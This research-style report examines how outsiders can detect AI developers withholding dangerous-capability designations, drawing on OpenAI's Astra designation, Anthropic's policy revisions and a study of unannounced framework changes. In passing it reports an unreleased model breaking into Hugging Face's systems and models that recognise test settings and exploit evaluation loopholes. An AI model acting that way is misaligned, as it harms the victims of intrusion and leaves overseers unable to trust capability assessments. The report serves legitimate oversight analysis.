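# Detecting designation avoidance from the public record of AI developers

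## What is designation avoidance, and what can an outsider see of it?

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out safeguards for different levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks. OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has its Frontier Safety Framework. Most of these commitments are voluntary, but a few jurisdictions have begun to legally require some of the practices, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

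The basic rule is that if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, the developer must have specified protections in place before releasing it or, in the worst cases, before continuing to build it. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which the stronger protections apply. A designation is the developer's formal declaration that a model has reached a threshold, or that the developer will treat it as if it had.

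Designations are expensive for the companies that make them. Designation avoidance means withholding, delaying or narrowing a designation because of its cost rather than for lack of evidence. The definition depends on motive, which companies do not publish, so an outsider has to infer it from documents, dates and test scores, all of which usually have some other explanation.

### One threshold and its price

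OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The framework then requires OpenAI to have security controls of a matching standard, safeguards against misuse before it releases the model, and safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's intentions) before it uses the model internally on a large scale.

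The Critical threshold is much higher. A model equipped with tools reaches it if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet discovered) of every severity level in many hardened real-world systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only the goal. In the safeguards column for this level, OpenAI committed to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

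Nobody had to act on that entry until August 2026. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet tighter security controls, and it had not yet designated the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the slowdown could delay the release. OpenAI designated the model on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026), its first designation at this level. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice-president, told reporters that the added security measures may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

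Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of what the company gave up that August was due to Astra's designation. OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement-learning training and held back its largest planned training run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. But OpenAI was also tightening its practices because another of its unreleased models had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

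Astra is also a counterexample to the view that developers never make designations that are commercially costly. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to avoid this designation but made it publicly, at the level where its own policy is strictest. It did so under unusual scrutiny, just after an embarrassing breach, so the case is weak evidence of what developers do when nobody is watching.

### Why a designation is not a test result

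OpenAI describes its finding on whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold as informed by test scores but also as a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Every model that the framework covers goes through automated tests, for which OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" in advance, a score suggesting that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI's own leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* confirms that the group's recommendations go to the company's leadership, which makes the final decision.

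So a score triggers nothing by itself. The full set of safeguards falls due when the company declares the threshold crossed, and the company decides whether to declare it. (OpenAI does promise to start work on safeguards earlier, once a model looks likely to cross.)

There are decent reasons to leave room for judgement. Tests can be badly built, and a mechanical rule would force a developer to make a burdensome designation because of a faulty test. Developers can also use judgement to be more cautious. A developer makes a precautionary designation when it cannot rule out a capability but has no proof that the model has it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards on roughly this basis, because testing could not exclude the possibility that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A rule-out is the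 contrary finding, in which the developer states that a model has not reached a threshold.

The reliability of either finding depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability, because weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI commits to testing with the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Even then, it treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what users may later draw out.

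Companies do fall short of this, and sometimes they admit it. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of changes to its policy, where it conceded in October 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included best-of-N, in which testers sample many answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which they ask the model to reason in writing before it answers. Anthropic judged the risk of having substantially underestimated its models to be low, and that may well be right. But the public knows about the gap because Anthropic chose to disclose it, and a company that kept quiet would have looked better.

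Developers report a model's tests and designations in a system card, which some call a model card. This is the main document an outsider can use.

### Avoidance, bias and honest doubt

If a developer concludes that a model has not reached a threshold and an outsider doubts that conclusion, at least three different things could have happened inside the company.

In deliberate avoidance, the people in charge believe the model has crossed the threshold but decline to say so because of what designation would cost. This is what people usually mean when they accuse a company of hiding something.

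In motivated judgement, people avoid a designation without lying or intending to avoid it. The evidence is mixed, everyone involved knows what a "yes" would do to the release schedule, and they keep resolving their doubts in the way that protects the schedule. They may think one more test is advisable, or that the alarming result looks like an artefact. Each step is defensible on its own, but this still counts as avoidance under the definition above because the consequences of a "yes" partly determined the judgement.

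Under ordinary uncertainty the evidence fails to settle the matter, and a team with nothing at stake would have written the same rule-out.

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. In the same notice, the company wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A company could have published those statements whether it was deliberately avoiding the designation, biased, or scrupulous, so these cases are hard to tell apart.

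Some details favour an innocent reading. Anthropic disclosed the difficulty voluntarily. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, and the main duty it described for a model over the threshold was to write a case about misalignment risks, which has much the same purpose. A developer that does most of the required work anyway avoids little work by withholding the label, so in any suspected case it is useful to check how much extra work the designation would have required.

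Developers' honest doubt about what their models can do is also becoming more common. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This makes avoidance harder to detect, because developers gain good excuses as their models approach the thresholds that are expensive to cross, which is also when they have more motive to avoid designation.

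### What one insider reported

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, to develop and promote the idea of these policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the drafting of version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026. When the company released it, he published a long account, under his own name, of working under the earlier version.

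That earlier version, in the wording of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Karnofsky's complaint concerned two of the higher thresholds: CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-5, for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. The company's leadership thought there was a reasonable probability that capabilities within two years would likely cross these thresholds. People generally understood the safeguards to include protecting the model against theft by state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree.

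A declaration could therefore have done the company extreme damage and, as he saw it, brought little discernible benefit to the public. He described enormous pressure to declare that the systems lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure and wished it were not there.

This testimony is valuable because it concerns motive, which no system card records, and because it comes from someone who was in a position to know. It is also partly an admission against interest, since employees do not usually volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under distorting pressure.

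This account should be treated with caution. It is one man's personal view of Anthropic and is not evidence about OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He was also defending a revision that removed much of the disincentive to declare, and making the old incentive look worse made that revision look better. His assurance about the calls themselves is weaker evidence than his report of the pressure, because people are better at recognising that they felt pressure than at judging whether they gave in to it. Someone whose judgement had drifted would sincerely report that it had not. Taken at face value, his account establishes a motive for avoiding designation, but he did not identify any model whose designation Anthropic withheld.

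Williams and Freund describe the same incentive on the research blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, though the views are theirs and not the Centre's. They write that declaring that a higher threshold had been reached would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to declare it and could have left the public with a misleading picture of the risk. They present this as one of Anthropic's own justifications for the revision and refer readers to Karnofsky's post, so their account is not independent evidence of the incentive.

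They add a point about the earlier policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors were not adopting similar ones. Had the company kept its pause commitment and relied on that clause, they argue, it would have had an incentive to claim that its model added little to existing risk, even when that was untrue. The pressure on the assessment would have remained but shifted to a different question. They are broadly sympathetic to the revision but point out that its new transparency measures still rely largely on Anthropic to assess and report on itself.

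### How a developer could do it

A company could escape a designation, knowingly or not, in several ways that leave very different evidence.

| Route | How it spares the developer the cost | Trace an outsider could find | Possible with no public trace? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | The developer redefines the dangerous level so that the model falls short of it | Different wording in two dated versions of the framework | No, provided someone has kept the old version |
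| Not testing | Without a result there is no finding to act on | A missing test in the system card | Yes, if the model stays internal or has no card |
| Testing weakly | Poor elicitation lowers the score | Missing techniques in the card's account of its methods; higher scores from outside testers | Yes, if the card omits the methods and no outsider tests the model |
| Reading a borderline result downwards | Internal judgement outweighs the score | A rule-out next to a score above the developer's own indicative level | Yes, if the developer publishes its conclusion without the scores or the level |
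| Calling a new model an update | Earlier findings carry over and fresh testing is unnecessary | A marked jump in ability with no new card | Partly: the release is public, the internal decision about coverage is not |
| Publishing late | Nobody can check the label while the model is already in use | The gap between the release date and the card's date | No |
| Declaring the label but narrowing its consequence | The designation stands and the safeguards behind it shrink | Amended safeguard requirements in the framework | Partly: amendments are public, internal exemptions may not be |

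OpenAI's framework covers any frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers an incremental update or a distilled model (a smaller one that OpenAI trains to imitate a larger one) only if its capability has risen unexpectedly and significantly. Where the category is ambiguous, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The distinction has a practical reason, since retesting every minor revision from scratch would waste a great deal of effort. But it also means that a classification no outsider sees can determine whether a model is tested under the framework.

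Anthropic made a change that fits the pattern of narrowing the consequence, whatever its motive. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 safeguards, it amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The company called the revision minor. In Karnofsky's later view, stopping such insiders would have been an unrealistic goal in the time available. That is a good reason to change a standard, but a company that wanted the label with weaker requirements would give the same reason.

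The timing of a framework change can also wrongly suggest avoidance. OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On August 18, 2026, when Astra was possibly at that threshold, OpenAI told reporters that it was rewriting the framework, Axios reported. Two weeks later it designated Astra under the existing definition, although a suspicious reader would have taken the announcement as an attempt to change the definition before it applied.

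In the table, the routes that are easy to see are those that require the developer to publish something or miss a date. Testing weakly and interpreting a result as less significant than it is require neither, and they are also what motivated judgement would most naturally lead to. A clean public record is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### The documents an outsider has

Developers write most of the record themselves.

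| Document | Who issues it | What an outsider can get from it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework, in all its versions | Developer | Thresholds, the safeguards they trigger, and which models count |
| Revision account, such as a changelog or marked-up comparison | Developer | The developer's own description of what it changed |
| System card or safety overview | Developer | Tests, designations and rule-outs for one model |
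| Announcement of a designation | Developer | The date and exact wording of the declaration |
| Risk Report and Frontier Safety Roadmap | Anthropic | An overall assessment of risk, and non-binding safety goals |
| Legal compliance framework | Developer | How the developer claims to meet statutory duties |
| External evaluation | Government institute or independent research group | A capability measurement that the developer did not make |
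| Tracker | Watchdog project | A record of what developers promised, published and changed |
| Press reports and personal accounts | News organisations; current and former staff | Briefings, internal disagreements, occasionally motive |

Developers change their frameworks often, so an outsider has to read a designation against the version in force on its date. Anthropic's log and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which is version 3.4 and took effect on July 8, together show nine versions in under three years.

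System cards and their companion documents are easier to date. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) the same day, with the Critical designation near the top.

The compliance documents are newer and easy to confuse with the voluntary frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) stated when it published the document on May 28 that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. Anthropic likewise has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Williams and Freund also mention periodic risk reports that companies must prepare under the Californian and European rules, but outsiders can use these only if someone makes them public.

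The documents that would settle most disputes are internal. OpenAI's Capabilities Report goes to its Safety Advisory Group, and employees can ask for a summary of the results and recommendations. The public gets what OpenAI chooses to release for major deployments. Under its policy, this includes the scope of testing and its reasons for deploying, but it may redact or summarise the material to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with its regular-clearance staff. It commits to outside review of the redactions only if it considers them significant and the model is "highly capable", which it defines as able to fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in sensitive fields.

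## How are two versions of a framework compared, and how much change goes unannounced?

Developers generally say in their frameworks that they will revise them periodically, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists this intention among the features such policies share. A new version is therefore not suspicious by itself. Detecting designation avoidance means checking whether the new wording would spare a model a designation that the old wording required, and whether the developer said so.

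To find unannounced changes, an outsider compares the old version of a framework with the new one, then checks the differences against the developer's own account of the revision. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) observed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that without change logs, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) makes both comparisons for 12 pairs of successive framework versions. It covers 12 developers and 43 framework files, and traces 710 commitments from one version to the next. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, describes it as the first systematic measurement of companies' unannounced edits, though the Midas Project, a watchdog group, was already logging them.

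### Collecting the versions

Comparing versions starts with a list of every version that has existed. Zhu looked first at the developers' framework pages and version histories, then at their announcement posts, and then at the Internet Archive, which keeps dated copies of web pages. Zhu could take leads from other people's trackers, but never relied on a tracker alone or assumed that a gap in the numbering meant another version existed. Fourteen of the files in the collection came from the Internet Archive.

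For each version, Zhu stored the original file, a plain-text copy, a note of where it came from, and a SHA-256 hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. Changing even one character produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they are reading the same document, and a developer cannot plausibly dispute what an old version contained.

A new hash shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters. ConductAtlas (2026), which monitors companies' policy pages, recorded a new hash for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on July 6, 2026. The only differences were a missing title line and a "Loading..." element near the top of the page.

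Five of the twelve developers have published only one numbered or dated version, so there is nothing to compare. Anthropic has nine versions, xAI has five and Google DeepMind has four. OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver have two each. That makes nineteen pairs of consecutive versions, and Zhu traced twelve of them for the main results.

### Files that change under the same label

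Developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu calls these replacements same-label re-uploads and found nine of them. Two people can both cite "version 1.1" but be reading different rules, and anyone checking a designation against the version in force on a given date could unknowingly use the wrong text.

Most of the nine changes were harmless. In one, Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. In another, Magic, a small AI developer, updated the baseline scores behind its testing trigger but did not change the trigger itself.

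Zhu judged two changes to be material, both to version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, which was dated February 3, 2025 and replaced in late March. Meta deleted a few words from the scope statement, so the framework no longer covered models that match the frontier of capability, only those that exceed it. It also changed what triggers a decision not to release a model, from "a catastrophic outcome" to "a threat scenario". Meta published no account of either change. Anyone who used a saved copy of the February file to judge a Meta model that summer would have applied a scope rule that Meta had already dropped.

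### Splitting the text into commitments

Software that marks every added and deleted word works well when a developer has edited a few sentences. It is much less useful for a document like version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which the company called a comprehensive rewrite, because the software would mark so much text that the important changes would be hard to find.

Zhu therefore compared commitments instead of words. A commitment is a statement in which the developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". Plain descriptions of standing practice count at full strength, since policy documents often state rules in the present tense. Definitions, descriptions of risk, reports of past tests and other people's duties do not count.

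Each commitment goes into one of nine categories, two of which are most directly relevant to designation. One covers when the developer must run tests and what result counts as crossing a threshold. The other covers what the developer must do after a given result. The remaining categories include testing methods, third-party involvement, disclosure and security.

For each commitment in the old version, the coder then looks for the passage in the new version that governs the same thing, even if the developer has moved or reworded it. The commitment may be equally strong, stronger, weaker or gone. It may also have moved to a companion document, such as a compliance framework, which Zhu records separately so that the move is not mistaken for a deletion. Finally, the coder looks for commitments in the new version that have no counterpart in the old one.

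A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence. Changing "will" to "aim to" is material, but renumbering a section is not. If a developer promises tests "including" four named types and later drops one, Zhu counts the change as material because the old wording guaranteed all four. Dropping a type from a list introduced by "for example" is not material, because the list was only an illustration.

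Some commitments become stricter in one respect and looser in another. Zhu flags these as mixed but codes them as weakened, which raises the count of weakenings.

### Checking each change against the developer's account

For every material change, the coder asks whether someone who had read only the developer's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

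In its 2026 framework, Meta changed its measure for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta reported this important change in those words in its changelog, so Zhu codes it as announced.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion of possible improvements to its framework every six months, and now promises one at least every twelve months. Its changelog entry was "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". A reader learns that the schedule changed but not that Microsoft relaxed it, so the change is only partly announced.

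In its first framework, the 2023 Beta, OpenAI committed to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. Version 2 has only a weaker, discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. None of the twelve items in OpenAI's changelog covers this change.

Only the developer's own publications count as its account of a revision. Karnofsky's long post about version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is excluded because he wrote it in a personal capacity, even though a reader could learn a good deal about the revision from it.

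Zhu combines the codes into two forms of the silent revision rate, the share of material changes that the account does not identify:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's revision from the Beta to version 2 contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18 of them, did not announce 10, and partly announced 14, naming the subject but not what happened to it. The strict rate of unannounced change includes the partly announced changes and is (10 + 14) ÷ 42, or 0.57 (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.71). The lenient rate counts only the 10 unannounced changes and is 10 ÷ 42, or 0.24 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.39). Which rate is more appropriate depends on how much detail one thinks a changelog should give. Both are imprecise because there are only 42 changes.

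### How much went unannounced

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Fully announced | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised list | 79 | 35 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | Itemised list | 42 | 18 | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
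| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised list | 27 | 14 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised list | 81 | 27 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised list | 21 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 0.71 | 0.25 |

Across these eight revisions, developers clearly announced a little over a third of their material changes, hinted at about another third, and did not mention the rest. The rate of unannounced change is therefore 64% (95% interval 59 to 69) under the strict measure, which counts hinted changes as unannounced, and 30% under the lenient one.

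The other four pairs that Zhu traced belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. With no account to check, Zhu gives xAI no rate and leaves it out of the totals, so the developer that explained least does not count against the industry's figure. Treating xAI's 88 material changes as silent raises the overall rates to about 71% strict and 43% lenient.

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments across the twelve pairs, 230 (75%) loosened the commitment by weakening, removing or relocating it. The share falls to 70% if the mixed cases are left out, and stays between 67% and 78% if any single developer is dropped. These figures exclude about 170 new commitments. With those included, weakenings make up just under half of all material change. The 75% figure on its own therefore gives too bleak an impression, since a framework can grow longer and more detailed overall while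 many of its old commitments become looser.

On the strict reading, developers were also less open about weakenings, failing to fully announce 70% of them compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, they left 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings entirely unmentioned, a gap that chance could easily produce. The main difference is that developers more often mentioned the subject of a weakening without saying that they had weakened it, as Microsoft did with its review schedule.

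Zhu also reports that weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. The finding is less robust than it sounds because there were few strengthenings to compare. OpenAI's revision had two, and Anthropic's version 3.0, Microsoft's revision and Naver's revision had four each. In each of these four revisions, recoding one strengthening as unannounced would reverse the result.

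### Thresholds and consequences

Developers did slightly better than average at announcing changes in the two categories that matter most for designation. For thresholds and testing triggers, the strict rate of unannounced changes is 60% and the lenient rate 18%, based on 60 changes. For consequences, the rates are 53% and 28%, based on 57 changes. The intervals are wide and Zhu did not test for differences between categories, so the figures don't show that developers take special care to announce these changes. They also don't support the idea that developers hide changes to thresholds more than other changes.

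The low lenient rate for thresholds means that an outsider usually knows where to look, because in about four cases out of five the developer's account at least hints that something in this area has changed. In well over half of cases, however, the outsider cannot learn from the account what changed. In a typical partial announcement, Google DeepMind described its capability levels as "sharpened" in a revision that removed the numerical anchor from one of them.

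The figures also limit what an outsider can infer from a single case in which a developer loosened a threshold without clearly announcing it. About two-thirds of all material changes go without a clear announcement, including changes to review schedules and other matters that have little to do with designation. The omission would probably look the same whether the company was avoiding a designation or its staff just write short changelogs.

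Zhu does not infer motive either, and treats silence only as evidence about what outsiders can see. Zhu considers two explanations from the sociology of organisations. One is that changelog writers record the changes they had in mind and overlook the rest, which would produce patchy accounts but no tilt towards hiding weakenings. The other is that organisations display their formal commitments to outsiders and are quieter about loosening them, which would produce that tilt. Zhu thinks the tilt fits the second explanation better, but allows that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new measures they worked on. Because the tilt appears only on the strict reading, it gives the second explanation modest support.

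### How far to trust the coding

Zhu, the study's only author, designed the codebook and settled the doubtful cases while holding the hypothesis under test. An agent built on one of Anthropic's Claude models first coded all 710 rows, giving its reasons and copying out the relevant passages. Zhu reviewed 244 rows individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45 and making one correction. The same model then recoded all the rows three times without seeing the earlier codes, and two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. No other person coded the rows independently.

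The models agreed very well on whether a commitment had materially changed. On the sample of fifty, the two extra coders scored 0.94 and 1.00 against the final codes on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. They scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether the developer had announced the change. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 and treat about 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The finding that frameworks change a great deal is therefore well supported, but the silent revision rate is less reliable because it depends on judging whether changes were announced.

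In an earlier version of the study, Zhu reported a strict rate of 67% and a lenient rate of 53%. After the repeat runs disagreed with the codes on 249 rows, Zhu re-examined those rows and moved more than 80 changes from silent to partly announced. The lenient rate fell to 30%, although the underlying documents had not changed. The strict rate barely moved because it counts both categories as silent. Its stability makes it the better rate to quote, with a note that it treats partial announcements as silence.

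It can be hard to decide whether a change was announced, and in one recoded case either decision is defensible. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to deleting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) if the company could not meet its security safeguards. Version 3.0 has no such commitment. Anthropic did not mention deletion in its announcement but did explain that it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". In the earlier version of the paper, Zhu cited this as a change that the account does not identify. The later version counts it as announced, because the announcement covers the whole class of commitments and makes the direction of the change clear.

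Using Claude to judge the candour of Anthropic and its competitors is an obvious conflict of interest. The results do not suggest that the models favoured Anthropic when coding the direction of change, since they coded 88% of its changes to existing commitments as weakenings, a higher share than for the other developers combined. Favouritism is harder to rule out in the coding of whether changes were announced, because Anthropic's revision to version 2.0 has one of the lowest lenient rates and every coder apart from Zhu was a Claude model. Repeat runs of the same model may also share its mistakes, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between independent people. Having people recode a few hundred rows would help a lot, and Zhu has released the documents and coding sheet they would need.

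The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides the text. If a developer writes one vague changelog entry about a section in which five commitments changed, counting by commitment can record five omissions where many readers would see one. Zhu recounted by section and got a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%. Both counts are valid, because a reader who cares about one threshold needs the detail of a count by commitment, while a count by section may be enough for someone who wants the general direction of the revision.

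A rate of 64% is high against a standard of full disclosure, but it may be normal for corporate documents. Nobody has measured whether companies in aviation or banking do better when they revise their safety policies, and a changelog that listed every shift in obligation would be long and tedious.

### Redlines, changelogs and announcements

The form of a company's account of its changes could matter more than the length. For version 3.0, the largest revision in the study, Anthropic explained its reasons at length in an account of more than 14,000 words and clearly announced 28 of 86 material changes. Google DeepMind described version 3.1 of its framework in 358 words and six bullet points and clearly announced 14 of 27.

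The statistical evidence for that contrast between itemised and narrative accounts is weak. Itemised accounts left 61% of changes without a full announcement, compared with 70% for narrative ones, and a test that accounts for the small sample of eight revisions cannot distinguish this gap from chance. Zhu finds that the strict rate tends to fall as developers publish more separate items, with a correlation of −0.58, but a correlation of that size can easily arise by chance with eight data points. It shrinks to −0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of changes. Microsoft also published six items but announced only 3 of its 21 changes.

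A redline is a copy of the document that marks every insertion and deletion. Anthropic's policy page has redlines for version 2.2 and the later updates, except version 3.0. The omission may be innocent, since a redline of a complete rewrite is hard to read, but it left the biggest revision without the most useful kind of record.

A revision published with a redline has a silent revision rate of zero by construction, because the redline shows every change. Zhu examined one such revision, Anthropic's update from version 3.0 to 3.1, which is separate from the twelve main pairs. Anthropic wrote that neither of its two main edits significantly changed the substance of the policy, and that the remaining edits were for style and clarity. Zhu found five material changes among 61 commitments, four that weakened a commitment and one that added one. All five were visible in the redline, but without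 it a reader would have had no clear announcement of two of them. One of those two changed the rule that brings an internal model within the scope of a Risk Report, and neither of Anthropic's written summaries mentioned it.

Anthropic's description may still have been honest, because Zhu's definition of a material change is deliberately broad, and a small change in scope can meet it while seeming trivial to the person who drafted it. But the case shows why outsiders should read the redline even when a changelog reports only "minor edits". They then have to work out which of the marked passages matter and in which direction each one moved. This redline contained fifteen marked blocks, six of which were purely editorial.

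### What the law requires when a framework changes

California enacted SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, the law requires large frontier developers to implement and publish frameworks and creates civil penalties for violations. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A developer that makes a "material modification" must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. Zhu points out that the law does not define a material modification.

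The European Union has a similar arrangement in its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety chapter was drafted by Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and their fellow working-group chairs. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must update their frameworks at least annually, according to Zhu's summary, and give each update to the European Commission's AI Office within five business days. The code also asks them to attach a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. The changelog is closer to a list of changes than California's justification is, but it doesn't have to cover every commitment. Developers also have to notify only the AI Office, not the public.

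An outsider checking for designation avoidance needs to know what a commitment was before a revision, what it is now, and whether it became stricter or looser. A justification explains why the revision was made, but a developer could truthfully and persuasively justify updating a threshold without revealing that a particular model would have crossed the old one. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text.

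There is little sign so far that the existing duties have made accounts more complete. The three revisions made before California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 have a combined strict rate of 60%, and the five made since then have a rate of 67%. This comparison cannot show what effect the law had, because there are so few revisions and the developers in each group are different.

SB 53 may give developers a new reason to loosen their wording. Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A cautious lawyer would advise replacing firm promises with flexible ones, whatever the company's models can do. Outsiders could not distinguish this revision from one intended to avoid a designation.

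It also matters which document the legal duties apply to. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update. In May and June 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in both that document and its Responsible Scaling Policy, and gave the same reason in both changelogs, "to better track the threat model of concern". Readers could not tell from either entry whether the threshold had gone up or down. They could compare the old and new wording in the redline of the Responsible Scaling Policy, but they had no way to do this for the compliance framework, because Anthropic had withdrawn its three earlier versions from the  portal where it publishes them by the time Zhu collected the documents.

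## Which framework changes make a dangerous-capability label less likely?

Most framework changes have little to do with whether a developer will designate a model. Zhu sorted roughly 480 material changes by subject, and only about a third concerned which capabilities the developer tests for, what triggers a test or counts as crossing a threshold, or what must follow from a result. An outsider looking for designation avoidance can ignore most of the rest.

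The framework changes that matter are moving the threshold, removing a trigger for testing, covering fewer models, and reducing the consequences of a designation.

| Kind of change | Developer and versions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | "Can or has been used" to make AI progress substantially faster ("e.g. 2x") than in 2020–2024 | "Has been used" to make it substantially faster than "historical rates" |
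| Dropping a trigger for testing | Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Full testing after a gain of "4x or more in Effective Compute" | No such trigger |
| Covering fewer models | OpenAI, Beta to 2 | No such exemption | Models derived from one below High ordinarily need no further safety measures |
| Lightening the consequence | Meta, 1.1 to 2 | "Do not release" a High model | "Deploy with mitigations" |
| Lightening the consequence | OpenAI, Beta to 2 | No such clause | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival ships a High or Critical system without comparable ones |

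### Moving the threshold

Google DeepMind's framework has a level for models that speed up AI research itself. Under version 2.0, a model reached this level if it could make AI progress substantially faster than in 2020–2024, or had already done so. Version 3.0 removed the 2020–2024 baseline and the "2x" figure for the speedup. It also removed the words "can or", so a model now qualifies only if it "has been used" to produce such a speedup.

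The change of verb looks more important than the loss of the "2x", which Zhu treats as the weakening but which was only an example. Ability was enough under the old wording, so a test before release could show whether a model qualified. The new wording requires the acceleration to have already happened, and a newly trained model has had no time to cause any. Google DeepMind could apply the new text honestly and still not designate a model until months after people had started using it. The new text also leaves out the baseline years, so if "historical rates" come to include the fast years after 2024, the threshold will keep rising.

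It is reasonable to count observed use in the definition. There is no agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress, and a record of what a model did in use is better evidence than a test meant to predict it. But the old definition already counted observed use, so these reasons don't justify removing ability, as the new text does.

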